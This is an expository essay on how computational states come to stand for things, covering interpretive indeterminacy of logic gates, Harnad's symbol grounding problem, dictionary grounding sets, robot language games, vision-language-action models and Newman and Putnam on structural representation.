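# How computational representations connect to the world: grounding and the limits of internal models

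## How a program's states come to stand for things

A computational representation is a physical state or pattern inside a computer that stands for something else. For example, a pattern of voltages in a memory chip may stand for a patient's weight. Nearly everything useful that computers do depends on such states, and the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith thought this dependence set computers apart from other machines. The designer of a toaster has some picture of bread in mind, but people who build a computer system also write their picture down inside the machine, which runs by manipulating what they wrote, as Smith observed in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985).

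Philosophers study how a program's states connect to the things they stand for because they want to know whether a machine's states could mean anything by themselves. Engineers have a more pressing reason to study this connection, since programs land aircraft and administer drugs, and a program can process its symbols without error while the aircraft or the patient comes to harm.

### States, symbols and referents

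Suppose a hospital program stores a patient's weight in eight memory cells, each at a high or a low voltage. An engineer could measure those voltages without knowing what the program is for. If she writes 1 for high and 0 for low, she gets 01000110, which is 70 as a binary number but the capital letter F in the standard code for English text. Even if she knows the digits mean 70, she can't tell from them whether that is a weight in kilograms, as it is here, or a heart rate in beats per minute.

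A hospital computer stores a patient's weight as a pattern of voltages, which people read as symbols. The stored pattern is the *representation*, and the patient's actual weight is its *referent*, the thing in the world that it stands for. An *interpretation* specifies what each symbol or state stands for. In this case, someone must first decide which voltages count as which symbols, and then what the symbols stand for. Everyday computer users rarely notice either stage because the manufacturer and the programmer have already settled both.

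### One gate, two functions

A logic gate is a small circuit that takes one or more input voltages and produces one output voltage. Engineers build processors from very large numbers of these gates. *The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) describes a gate with two inputs, in which every voltage falls in either a low range (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or a high range (1.0 to 1.5 volts). The output is high when both inputs are high, and low otherwise. The left-hand column below shows this physical behaviour, and the other two columns show the same four rows with the voltages relabelled as 1s and 0s.

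| Voltages (inputs → output) | High read as 1, low as 0 | High read as 0, low as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| low, low → low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high → low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low → low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high → high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The middle column is the truth table for AND, in which the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. The right-hand column is the truth table for OR, in which the output is 1 when at least one input is 1. The circuit is the same in both columns. The electronic engineer Ralph Slutz had a similar example in about 1950.

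Suppose each of the gate's inputs comes from a sensor on a different door, high when the door is shut and low when it is open. A high output means both doors are shut, and a low output means at least one is open. A guard who checks whether both are shut is using the gate as AND, while a guard who checks whether either is open is using it as OR. Both get correct answers from the same circuit, and no further measurement of the voltages would show which guard is right about the function.

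Fresco and colleagues point out that this freedom does not extend to the left-hand column, which lists the physical voltages. The claim that a device turns certain voltages into certain others is a scientific hypothesis, which a voltmeter can refute. If people could fill in that column as they pleased, any object could count as computing anything, a view that Fresco and colleagues find implausible. Some functions also stay the same when the labels 0 and 1 are swapped. A NOT gate turns high into low and low into high, so it is a NOT gate whichever voltage one reads as 1. The same holds for any circuit built entirely from parts whose functions are unchanged by the swap.

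One could try to remove the ambiguity by identifying a computation with its voltages and ignoring the labels. Fresco and colleagues object to a proposal of this sort because it implies that an AND gate running on water pressure computes a different function from an electrical one, and that two electrical gates with different voltage ranges also compute different functions. This seems a good reason to reject it, since the purpose of the labels is to let engineers ignore such differences. Other philosophers instead let what the states represent decide which function the device computes. They may well be right, but this makes it hard to explain representation by computation, because the computation would already depend on what the states represent.

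Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir distinguish the ambiguity that comes from swapping labels from a second kind, which comes from how people group a system's physical states before labeling them. For example, a circuit with three voltage levels might produce a high output when both inputs are high, a low output when both are low, and a medium output otherwise. Even if "high" always means 1, the circuit computes AND when medium is grouped with low and OR when medium is grouped with high.

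### From gates to whole programs

A whole program, like a single logic gate, can be interpreted in more than one way. In his survey *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, Rapaport (2015) recalls a thought experiment by the philosopher Jerry Fodor in which one computer simulates the Six Day War and another plays chess, yet both go through identical internal steps. Whether they are running one program or two depends on whether we distinguish programs by their internal steps or by their purposes.

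The function a machine computes can depend on what its symbols stand for. For example, a machine takes a row of strokes and doubles it. If *n* strokes stand for the number *n*, the machine computes 2*n*. Some textbooks instead let *n* + 1 strokes stand for *n*, so that a single stroke can stand for zero. Under that convention, the same machine computes 2*n* + 1. The number 3 is written as four strokes, which the machine doubles to eight, and eight strokes stand for 7.

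Whether a machine is right depends on both what it does and what someone takes its marks to stand for. Suppose a machine that finds greatest common divisors receives the numerals 115 and 20 and prints 5. In decimal notation, the answer is correct. But as Rapaport notes in discussing an example of the philosopher Michael Rescorla's, those numerals name 187 and 26 in base 13. The greatest common divisor of 187 and 26 is 1, so under that reading the machine has made a mistake.

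### Derived and intrinsic meaning

In all these cases the meaning came from people. Philosophers call such meaning *derived* because it depends on an outside interpreter. *Intrinsic* meaning, which many of them call "original", would belong to a system whether or not anyone interprets it. Philosophers traditionally call the general property of being about something "intentionality", a word that has no special link with doing things on purpose. *Intentionality* (Speaks, 2007) gives "aboutness" as its nearest synonym.

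Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in an encyclopedia entry called *Intentionality*, set out the usual case for distinguishing original from derived meaning. The ink marks "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" are about Napoleon because they form a sentence in a language whose speakers have beliefs about Napoleon and wish to communicate them. A printed encyclopedia has derived meaning in the same way. On the usual view, a computer that holds the encyclopedia's contents and answers typed questions is still a tool, and its answers mean what they do because of how people use it, even though a naive user might think that someone inside it knew about Napoleon.

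An American drinks machine enters a certain internal state whenever its detector accepts a quarter, and its designers take that state to mean that a genuine U.S. quarter has arrived. If a worthless slug of the right size and weight triggers the state, the machine has made an error. For some years, Panama's quarter-balboa was struck from U.S. quarter stock, and vending machines could not tell the two coins apart. If the machine is shipped to Panama to accept quarter-balboas, its detector works exactly as before, but the state now stands for the arrival of a quarter-balboa, and a U.S. quarter triggers it by mistake. What the state stands for has changed because the people around the machine have different purposes, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

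Whether human thoughts are any different is in dispute. Many philosophers hold that they are, and that sentences, maps and coin detectors ultimately get their meaning from thoughts. Dennett and Haugeland describe a contrary approach as the most promising. It treats the contrast between original and derived meaning as a strong intuition that a scientific account of the mind should give up. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) replies that Dennett's later arguments against original meaning fail, at least for the contents of thoughts. The distinction is useful even to someone undecided, because almost everyone agrees that the coin detector's meaning is derived. The harder cases are systems that sense, act or learn, and whose states nobody assigned a meaning to. For them the question is whether there is *grounding*, something that connects a representation to its referent without relying on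 an interpreter. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem.

A representation may also have no referent. People who believed in Poseidon had beliefs about a god, who did not exist, rather than about their idea of him. Similarly, a payroll system may hold a well-formed record of an employee whom a fraudster invented. An account of how states come to stand for things must therefore allow for states that have no referent but still differ in what they appear to be about.

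### Four senses of "model"

Much of the writing on these subjects turns on the word "model", which has at least four meanings that matter here.

A *domain model* is the designers' simplified picture of the part of the world that a program deals with. The designers of Smith's drug-dosing system might treat the rate at which a patient absorbs a drug as proportional to body weight and ignore the patient's taste in music. This is *abstraction*, treating different situations as the same by ignoring some of their features. Every designer has to do it, but sometimes an ignored feature turns out to matter. Some traffic lights change when a buried metal detector registers a car. Their designers modeled vehicles as containing a good deal of metal, so cyclists can wait at them for a long time. The computer scientist Dines Bjørner, who has made the study of domains into a method of its own, insists in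 *Domain Analysis & Description* (2025) that engineers must understand the domain before they can prescribe what the software should do, let alone specify the software.

An *internal model* is a structure inside a system that mirrors some part of the world and guides what the system does. Smith imagines an industrial robot that forms a three-dimensional representation of a wheel assembly passing on a conveyor belt and uses it to steer its arm. Programmers can write an internal model into the machine as a domain model, or the system can learn one. For a learned model, there may be no document or designer's intention to compare it with.

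A domain model describes something, but in mathematical logic "model" means almost the opposite, an interpretation that makes a description true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* gives the example "He is killing all of them", which is neither true nor false until someone specifies who "he" and "them" are. In one interpretation, "he" refers to Alfonso Arblaster and "them" to the pigeons in his loft. If Arblaster is killing all those pigeons, that interpretation is a *model* of the sentence.

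A description can have many such models, including ones its writer never thought of. Khlentzos (2025), in *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*, gives the example of a tiny theory about three sprinters, with a name for each and one predicate that applies to the first and third but not the second. If the names stand for the numbers 3, 4 and 5 and the predicate means "is odd", every sentence of the theory is true, but the theory is now about arithmetic. This resembles the AND/OR gate, except that the ambiguity here is in what the symbols stand for.

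Finally, a *language model* is a neural network trained to predict text. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a great many numerical settings that training adjusts. The name "language model" leaves open whether the network contains an internal model of anything besides text.

### The chain from program to world

Smith's diagram puts the program on the left, the domain model in the middle and the world on the right. The first link, between the program and the domain model, holds in the dosing system if the program calculates absorption by the formula that the designers chose. A typing error in the formula would break it. The second link, between the domain model and the world, fails if some patients absorb the drug at a rate that their weight does not predict, however carefully the programmers worked. Rapaport describes computers as twice removed from reality because they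 deal with representations of a model that already leaves things out.

This chain raises two questions. The first is about meaning: what ties an internal state to its referent? People can ask this about a single state in a single machine. The second is about reliability: if a program is right about its domain model, is it therefore right about the world? This question arises even when nobody doubts what the program's symbols stand for.

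What a program's states stand for is a separate question from whether the program works in the world. Rapaport once watched a demonstration in which a block-stacking robot picked up a block that was not correctly placed, dropped it, and went on executing its program "perfectly" with nothing in its grip. The designers had settled what the program's symbols stood for, but that did not keep the block in the gripper. Conversely, the coin detector can do its job for years in Panama even though, on the usual view, its states have no meaning of their own.

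A state can be wrong only if it stands for something, so anyone who says a program has made an error is assuming some interpretation of its states. For most engineering purposes, the designers' interpretation is enough, and engineers can then study reliability without a theory of intrinsic meaning. They can't rely on that interpretation when a system has learned its internal states and no designer has specified what they stand for.

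## The symbol grounding problem, and grounding through sensing and action

The symbols in a payroll program can get their meaning from its designers, who know what they stand for. Human thoughts can't get their meaning this way, because nobody assigns referents to them from outside. In the 1980s, though, a leading theory in cognitive science held that the mind is a kind of program and that thinking consists of manipulating symbols by rules. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, objected that this theory leaves out whatever connects the symbols to their referents. He proposed that a system could get this connection through its senses, and much of the later work on grounding starts from his proposal.

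### Symbol systems and borrowed meaning

Harnad's definition of a symbol system has eight parts, and long addition on paper satisfies all of them. It uses physical marks with arbitrary shapes (1) and explicit rules for manipulating them (2), such as "write the 2 and carry the 1". The rules are themselves strings of marks (3), and they apply to marks purely by shape (4), so a child can add correctly without knowing what a number is. Following the rules means combining and recombining marks (5). Some marks are basic, like the ten digits (6), and others are composite, like "352" or a whole sum (7). A single interpretation fits the entire system (8), with each numeral standing for a number and each correct sum for a fact about numbers.

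A thermostat does not meet the definition because, although we can describe it as following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", it does not contain that rule as a string of marks that can be taken apart and recombined.

The eighth property makes symbol systems useful but also misleading. People easily come to think that the meaning is in the strings when one interpretation consistently fits thousands of them. But the rules work on the symbols' shapes, and would produce the same strings if nobody had ever interpreted them. Harnad calls such meaning "parasitic" on the meanings in our heads. Because this meaning is derived, a theory that treats thoughts as symbols of this kind has not explained how thoughts come to mean anything.

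Harnad did not think every program needed symbols with intrinsic meaning. An engineer building an automated dictionary, for example, has no reason to require them. But he suspected that ungrounded symbols caused a common failure in AI programs. A program would answer questions about a scene sensibly for a while, then give answers implying that a telephone disappears when someone hangs up and leaves the room. Programmers could add the missing fact, but they could not anticipate every other fact the program would need.

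### The Chinese Room and the robot

One of Harnad's two illustrations comes from the philosopher John Searle. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a large supply of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in more Chinese characters, and he uses the rules to choose which characters to pass back, going only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the incoming characters are questions about a story, or that the ones he sends out are answers as good as a native speaker's. He does everything a computer running the same program would do, yet he understands nothing of the story. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding.

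Harnad illustrates the problem with a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. If someone who speaks only English tries to learn Chinese from it, each character she looks up leads only to more characters. Learning Chinese this way would be very hard but perhaps not impossible. Scholars have deciphered ancient scripts in roughly this way, though they could draw on a first language and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thinks she could not learn Chinese from the dictionary as her *first* language, because she would have only other characters to connect the characters to. He adds that reading all of Chinese literature would not help, and he later reached the same conclusion about language models in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*.

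One obvious remedy is to put the computer in a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it can perceive and act. Searle calls this the "robot reply". He answers that anyone who proposes it has already conceded that thinking takes more than manipulating symbols. He then changes his thought experiment so that some of the characters he receives in the room come from the robot's camera, and some of those he sends out drive its motors. He doesn't know this and goes on matching shapes to shapes, so he understands no more than before.

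Harnad accepts Searle's Chinese room argument against programs that only manipulate symbols, but he doesn't think it applies to every robot. *There is Only One Mind/Body Problem* (Harnad, 2008) distinguishes two tests for machines. Alan Turing's original test requires a machine to converse in writing like a person for as long as anyone cares to continue. Harnad's "Total Turing Test" also requires it to recognize and handle the things it talks about as well as a person does. Searle could memorize a program that passes the written test and carry it out himself without understanding a word, so passing that test doesn't show understanding. Harnad argues that the total test is immune to this objection, apparently because Searle could take over a robot's symbol manipulation but not the work of its sensors.

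It is hard to say how much this protects Harnad's proposal from Searle's argument. Harnad wants neural networks to do the recognizing, but a digital computer can simulate a neural network, and Searle could carry out that simulation with pencil and paper. Harnad concedes in a footnote that if simulated networks can do everything real ones can, they are just another family of symbolic programs. Searle could then do the work of every part except the sensors and motors, and it is not obvious why those parts should make the difference between understanding and not understanding.

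### From sensory patterns to names

Defenders of the symbolic theory answered the grounding problem by proposing to connect the symbols to the world "in the right way". Harnad thought they underestimated how hard this is, because telling horses from mules, donkeys and stones is a large part of what a mind has to do, and a camera added to a finished symbol system can't do it.

His own proposal begins with two human abilities. *Discriminating* is judging whether two things look the same and how much they differ. *Identifying* is giving the same name to everything of one kind. A person might easily tell two animals apart without knowing what either is.

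Harnad proposes that discrimination uses *iconic representations*. A horse in front of someone casts a pattern of light on the retina, and an iconic representation is an internal copy that preserves the shape of that pattern. To compare two animals, the system in effect lays one copy over the other and measures the mismatch. But icons are useless for identification, because the same horse casts a different pattern from every angle, which produces too many icons, and because the icons of horses blend into the icons of mules.

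Identification therefore needs *categorical representations*, which are icons reduced to the *invariant features* that reliably distinguish members of a category from things they might be confused with. Which features are useful depends on the alternatives. Having four legs distinguishes horses from people but not from donkeys. Harnad allows that some feature detectors are innate but thinks people learn most of them. A neural network could do this learning. It receives an icon, produces a name and gets feedback on whether the name was right, and each correction adjusts the weight it gives to different features.

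At this stage the system produces "horse" when there is a horse in view, but Harnad does not yet count "horse" as a symbol with a meaning. The name is only a label that goes with a certain sort of input, and a camera image has just as good a connection to the horse. Symbols also have to combine into strings that describe things, as properties (5) and (7) of his definition require. His example of how this could happen has three steps:

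1. By seeing many animals and getting feedback on their names, a learner acquires a detector for horses and the name "horse".
2. She acquires a detector for stripes and the name "stripes" in the same way.
3. Someone tells her that a zebra is a horse with stripes.

She has never seen a zebra, but she knows that the word means "striped horse". When she first sees one, her horse detector and her stripe detector both respond, and she can name the animal correctly. "Zebra" has *inherited* its grounding from the two words in its definition. The Chinese dictionary entry for zebra also amounts to "striped horse". That entry is enough for a reader who can recognize horses and stripes, but the woman with only a dictionary would have had to look up two more entries.

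The definition is imperfect, since a horse under a striped blanket would also fit it. Harnad accepts this because he treats all such features as provisional. People may have first applied the word "gold" to anything shiny and yellow, then had to find better features when they discovered fool's gold. He also grants that the learner needs words like "and" and "not", which don't refer to anything the learner could detect.

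A more serious worry is that the invariant features may not exist, since there might be no feature common to every view of every horse. The philosopher Jerry Fodor used this possibility to argue that many concepts must be innate. Harnad replied that people do tell horses from other animals by looking, so the sensory patterns must contain enough information to distinguish them, and that nobody had searched for it properly. Image-recognition networks partly support his reply, because they sort photographs of animals well, which they could not do if the photographs lacked the necessary information. But a network may rely on different features that each cover only some horses, so its success doesn't show that all horses share one set.

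Harnad ends with two tests for whether a system's symbols are grounded. It must satisfy the eight-part definition, and it must be able to discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. He doesn't claim that passing both tests proves a system has conscious experience of meaning anything. But if its abilities are on a human scale, he thinks passing them is the best evidence of such experience anyone could get.

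### How many words need direct grounding

Harnad's group used dictionaries to investigate how many words a person has to learn directly if new words can inherit their grounding. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014) turned four English dictionaries into networks, with an arrow from each word to every word whose definition uses it. They counted only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, ignored word order, and kept only the first meaning of each word.

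The method is easiest to follow on a dictionary with six entries:

| Word | Definition | Words that point to it |
|---|---|---|
| light | not dark | dark |
| dark | not light | light |
| stripe | a dark line | dark, line |
| line | a stripe | stripe |
| grey | between light and dark | light, dark |
| smudge | a grey line | grey, line |

The first step is to delete every word that no definition uses, since nobody needs it to learn another word. Here that word is "smudge". Once "smudge" is deleted, no remaining definition uses "grey", so "grey" is deleted too. Each of the other four words still appears in a remaining definition, so the deletions stop. These four words are the *kernel* of the dictionary.

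Two of them, "light" and "dark", are defined only by each other, and they form the *core*. "Line" and "stripe" also define each other, but "stripe" depends on "dark" as well. A small group like this, inside the kernel but outside the core, is a *satellite*.

Anyone who knows the four kernel words can work out the other two, but fewer are enough. Someone who knows only "light" and "line" can work out that "dark" is "not light" and that a stripe is a dark line, and then work out "grey" and "smudge". Knowing only "light" would not be enough, because "line" and "stripe" are each defined using the other. The smallest sufficient set, which Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues call a *minimal grounding set*, has two words here. There are four such sets, each made up of either "light" or "dark" and either "line" or "stripe".

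A set of known words is enough to learn the rest of a dictionary from its definitions when every loop of definitions contains at least one of them. If some loop contains none, a reader can't learn any of the words in it by looking them up. If every loop contains a known word, she can start from any unknown word, move to an unknown word in its definition, and repeat. She can't return to a word she has already passed through, because that would complete a loop of unknown words. The dictionary is finite, so she must eventually reach an unknown word whose definition contains only known ones. She learns that word and starts again, until she knows them all.

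No known method finds the smallest such set quickly for every large network. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues found exact minimal sets for the two smaller dictionaries. For the two larger ones, they found sets close to the smallest possible after several days of computing.

| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Core | Satellites | Minimal grounding set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 2,009 | 232 | 373 |
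| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 1,786 | 540 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 6,392 | 3,410 | about 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 7,977 | 2,978 | about 1,396 |

The kernel is between 7.5 and 12 percent of each dictionary, and the minimal grounding set is about 1.5 percent or a little less. The publishers of Cambridge and Longman, which are dictionaries for learners of English, meant to write every definition with a vocabulary of 2,000 words. They did not keep to it strictly, but their dictionaries' minimal sets are less than a quarter of that size. As in the toy dictionary, every minimal set the researchers found includes words from both the core and the satellites. A real dictionary has a vast number of minimal sets.

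These numbers probably underestimate what a person would need. In the toy dictionary, only the word "not" distinguishes "light" from "dark", and the analysis ignores that word. More generally, the method assumes that a reader who knows the main words in a definition understands the definition. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues expect people to learn words from both experience and definitions throughout life, with direct experience necessary only at the start. They think it almost certainly false that people learn a minimal set from experience and everything else from definitions.

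Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues also compared the groups of words on how often people use them, how early they learn them and how concrete the words are. Core words are more common and learned earlier than satellite words, which in turn are more common and learned earlier than the rest. They read this as a sign that people learn the grounding words first, through the senses. I am wary of that reading because the differences are small, the age effect shrinks considerably after allowing for frequency, and people who write dictionaries have an obvious reason to define rare words with common ones.

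Words in the core are less concrete than those in the satellites, and about as concrete as those outside the kernel. This is also unexpected if people learned the core through their senses, since words learned that way should be especially concrete.

Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues point out that the dictionary network is itself ungrounded. By their counts, only around a thousand words need to be grounded directly, rather than tens of thousands, but something other than a dictionary still has to connect those words to their referents.

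### Robots that develop their own words

The AI researcher Luc Steels thought that robots had already made this connection. In *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?* (Steels, 2008), he calls a symbol grounded when there is an effective method for deciding which objects it applies to, such as a program that classifies camera images. By this standard, AI had grounded symbols in the early 1970s. The robot Shakey could carry out a command to go into the next room and approach the big pyramid in the corner. Its program analysed the sentence, built an internal model of the rooms from what the robot perceived, and planned a route.

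But Shakey's designers had decided what "big" and "pyramid" should mean and written this into the program. Steels accepts that Searle had a point here, because the meanings came from people. Later researchers let robots learn from examples how to apply words. Deb Roy and his collaborators, for instance, gave a robot sentences paired with situations, and it gradually learned to use the words in new situations. Steels was impressed but did not consider the problem solved, because people had chosen the examples and supplied the English words.

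Steels's solution was to have artificial agents develop both the categories and the words among themselves. In a colour guessing game, one agent chooses a colour sample from several, finds a category that distinguishes it from the others, and utters the word it has linked to that category. The other agent uses its own categories to guess which sample the word refers to. When a guess is wrong, the agents adjust their categories or words. Steels compares this to a dinner guest who asks for the wine and gets the vinegar, and both people then know to look at the bottles more carefully. He offers the agents' increasing success in such games as the objective test of his claim.

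The games improve on the coin detector, whose states stood for whatever its owners needed them to. In the guessing game, a word picks out whatever colours the agents use it for, without an engineer having to list them. But people decided to set up the game, to make colour matter in it, and what would count as winning. Rising success shows that the agents have coordinated their words with one another and with the samples, but not that they have the range of abilities Harnad's behavioural test demands.

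A few years later, Cangelosi reviewed the field in *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*. He judged that research was most needed on how a system moves from labels tied directly to things to symbols that relate to other symbols, as when it learns "zebra" from "horse" and "stripes". The dictionary results depend on this step, because it allows a small set of directly grounded words to define the rest.

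### The ban on smuggled meaning

Steels's complaint about Shakey suggests a general test, which is whether people supplied the meaning at any point. Taddeo and Floridi's *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005) made this an explicit requirement, the "zero semantical commitment condition". A robot that satisfies it starts with no built-in meanings, and nobody who already has meanings may supply them later. The robot may have sensors, motors and learning procedures, as long as none of these already involves meaning.

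Taddeo and Floridi applied the condition to eight proposals and concluded that all of them fail. Their case against Harnad concerns how the neural network finds its invariant features. A robot with a camera might, for example, have to learn the category "quadruped animal". If its designers train the network on labelled examples, the labels contain the designers' way of classifying animals. If the network looks for patterns without labels, the designers still have to build in biases that favour some patterns over others, and then check whether the results make sense. Taddeo and Floridi argue that the meaning comes from outside in both cases. They raise the same objection to simulations by Cangelosi, Harnad and others, in which networks learned names for categories and then acquired new names by combining them.

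They later made their own proposal, action-based semantics, which describes a robot with two parts. One part moves around and enters different internal states as it performs different actions. The other monitors those states and attaches symbols to them. A symbol's first meaning is the internal state that accompanies an action, such as turning left, so the robot needs no prior concepts to acquire it.

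The philosopher Krystyna Bielecka objected that this proposal fails its own condition, leaves the relation between symbols and internal states too loose, and gives symbols no way to misrepresent. The last objection seems especially damaging. If a symbol just means the state that triggers it, the robot can never apply it wrongly, whereas a person can mistake a mule for a horse.

Of these researchers, only Taddeo and Floridi believe their own proposal meets the condition, and Bielecka disagrees. Steels's agents don't use labels, but they have built-in biases and a goal that people chose, and the 2005 review disqualified other systems on those grounds.

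The condition may be too strict. For example, a robot's vision program might group neighbouring patches of similar colour. This could count as a permitted operation on pixels or as forbidden knowledge about what objects look like, and the condition gives no clear way to decide. Human infants also have unlearned perceptual biases. If these don't prevent a child's words from having intrinsic meaning, similar biases should not disqualify a robot merely because engineers supplied them.

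It may be more useful to ask what corrects the system when it gets a category wrong. In Harnad's 2008 account, the consequences of the mistake do. An animal that eats a poisonous mushroom becomes ill however people classify the mushroom, whereas a label in a training set records somebody's opinion. For this reason, Harnad puts more weight on action in his more recent writing. The learner has to find out how to do the right thing with the right kind of thing, which is harder than naming it afterwards.

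### Robots trained on images, language and action

The robots of 2025 and 2026 come closer to this than Shakey did. Many of them run on *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that take in camera images and an instruction in words and produce movements. Examples include Google's Gemini Robotics and the π series from the company Physical Intelligence. Coelho Mollo and Millière write in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that these models are trained on a combination of images, language, sequences of movements, readings of the robot's bodily position, and descriptions of the larger task.

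Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast this with an older arrangement, in which engineers attach a finished language model to a robot and a separate controller turns its output into movements. They argue that this gives the language model no new connection to the world, because nothing about the model changes when the robot moves. In a vision-language-action model, the same training shapes how the network responds to words, images and bodily position. If the instruction is to put a cup in the sink, an internal state that distinguishes cups from bowls can help the network produce the right movement, so training will tend to preserve that state. In their view, this history of selection matters more than having a camera or a body.

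The training is not always as close to Harnad's picture as this suggests. When a network learns by imitating recorded movements, its settings change according to how well its output matches the recording, whether or not any cup reaches the sink. Learning from the results of the robot's own attempts would be closer to what he had in mind. People also write the instructions and task descriptions, so these systems clearly fail Taddeo and Floridi's condition. Searle could also give the same answer he gave to the robot reply, because these systems run on digital computers.

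Coelho Mollo and Millière base their argument on how these robots learn and do not report how often the robots succeed. An overall success rate would not settle much about grounding, because a robot might do well in a familiar kitchen by reproducing movements from its training. A more informative test, based on Harnad's zebra example, would be to train a robot on mugs and on striped objects but never on a striped mug, and then count how often it fetches the striped mug when asked.

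## What makes an internal state about one thing rather than another

Suppose a robot passes the striped-mug test, and engineers find an internal state that becomes active whenever the robot reaches for a mug. The state might be about mugs, about anything with a handle, or about a certain pattern of light in the camera. The engineers can't tell which from the robot's successes, because all three were present each time.

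A representation's *content* is what it is about. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) calls the problem of what determines content the "content question". This problem also arises in neuroscience, where researchers may agree on when certain neurons fire in an animal watching another, and on what the animal does next, but still disagree about whether the neurons represent the other animal's goal or only its movements.

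Any account of what an internal state is about has to allow for the state to be mistaken, which Bielecka thought Taddeo and Floridi's theory failed to do. Philosophers have looked for an answer in how a system's states relate to one another, in what triggers them, and in the history that produced them.

### Mirroring a structure

A diagram can show who knows whom in a group of people, with a dot for each person and a line between every two who know each other. The dots look nothing like people, but the diagram and the group have the same *structure*. Newman (1928) uses this example to define the term in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*. Two collections have the same structure when their members can be paired one to one so that a relation holds between two members of one collection exactly when a corresponding relation holds between their partners in the other.

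On one view, a system represents whatever its internal relations mirror. For example, a cleaning robot might have three records in its memory, A, B and C, with one link joining A to B and another joining B to C. The robot works in a flat where one door connects the kitchen to the hall and another connects the hall to the study. The records seem to be a map of the flat, with A as the kitchen, B as the hall and C as the study.

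But there are six ways to pair three records with three rooms, and every one of them fits. Suppose that only the kitchen has a sink and only the study has a desk:

| A | B | C | What a link between two records stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| kitchen | hall | study | a door connects the two rooms |
| study | hall | kitchen | a door connects the two rooms |
| hall | kitchen | study | exactly one of the two rooms has a sink |
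| study | kitchen | hall | exactly one of the two rooms has a sink |
| kitchen | study | hall | exactly one of the two rooms has a desk |
| hall | study | kitchen | exactly one of the two rooms has a desk |

If we know that links stand for doors, we can rule out all but the top two rows, but the robot's records still don't distinguish the kitchen from the study. If we know only which records the links join, we can't rule out any row.

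Newman raised this difficulty against the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we can know the structure of the physical world beyond our perceptions but nothing else about it. Newman replied that we would then know only that *some* relation gives the world that structure. Any collection with the right number of members has such a relation, so we would learn only how many things there are. From the robot's map of the flat, we would learn only that there are three rooms.

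Newman argued that real relations are too easy to find for it to help to require a real relation rather than a list of pairs drawn up to fit. In his example, the required relation joins one of four objects to each of the others. He names that object with a Roman letter and the rest with Greek letters, and the relation is then "denoted by letters of different alphabets".

That relation is obviously trivial, but Newman saw no way to exclude trivial relations if all we know about any relation is which things it joins. He concluded that Russell would have to accept that we know at least one relation directly, such as one event happening next to another.

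Hilary Putnam reached a similar conclusion about language with the permutation argument. We can apply it to the robot by taking the intended reading of its records, in the top row of the table, and swapping the kitchen and the hall throughout. "A" now names the hall and "B" names the kitchen. "Linked" also changes its meaning, so that two rooms count as linked when a door connects their counterparts. The kitchen and the hall are each other's counterparts, and the study is its own.

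If "A" names the kitchen, "B" the hall and "C" the study, and "is linked to" means "is connected by a door to", then "A is linked to B" is true and "A is linked to C" is false, because a door connects the kitchen to the hall but none connects the kitchen to the study. We can reinterpret these words so that "A" names the hall and "B" names the kitchen. The kitchen and the hall are now each other's counterparts, the study is its own, and "is linked to" applies to two rooms when a door connects their counterparts. Both sentences keep their truth values, because the counterparts of the rooms they now name are the rooms they named before. The same goes for every other sentence built from these words, including general ones like "something is linked to two things". We therefore can't tell whether "A" names the kitchen or the hall by adding more true sentences.

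The tiny theory about sprinters could be reread as a theory about numbers. Putnam's argument shows that insisting the theory is about people would not leave only one reading, because rival readings can be about the same objects. Both readings of the robot's records, for example, are about the same three rooms.

A natural response is that "A" names the kitchen because the kitchen caused the robot to create that record. Putnam replied that this only adds another sentence to the theory, and that the word "caused" can have unintended readings too. His critics answer that causation itself connects the record to the kitchen, whether or not anyone describes it. They seem to be right, but accepting their answer means giving up the idea that structure alone determines what a record is about.

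On a purely structural theory, a computer's states represent things in the world if the states can be mapped onto those things. But there are always far too many such mappings to determine what a state is about. Anyone who holds that a language model's word vectors represent the world by sharing its structure also has to explain what rules out the other mappings.

Structure can still matter once something else has determined the relevant relation. Shea uses it to help explain the "cognitive map" in a rat's brain, for example, but he requires that the rat use the correspondence. The cleaning robot uses its links to plan routes through doors, and nothing it does depends on which rooms have sinks.

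### Whether a rock runs every program

Putnam also argued that mappings are so easy to find that they can't even settle which program a system is running. His argument concerns *finite-state automata*, abstract machines with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. A very simple one alternates between states A and B.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out how Putnam finds this automaton in any ordinary object, such as a rock, between 12:00 and 12:07:

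1. The rock's exact physical condition never repeats, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it slightly.
2. Its conditions during the first minute therefore differ from those during the second, and so on for all seven minutes.
3. Let "A" cover every condition the rock was in during minutes one, three, five and seven, and let "B" cover the rest.
4. The rock has now gone through A, B, A, B, A, B and A, as the automaton requires.

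The same method works for any other sequence. Searle similarly claimed that someone could interpret his wall as running the word processor WordStar. If these arguments are right, anyone who thinks that running the right program is enough to have a mind must accept that rocks have minds.

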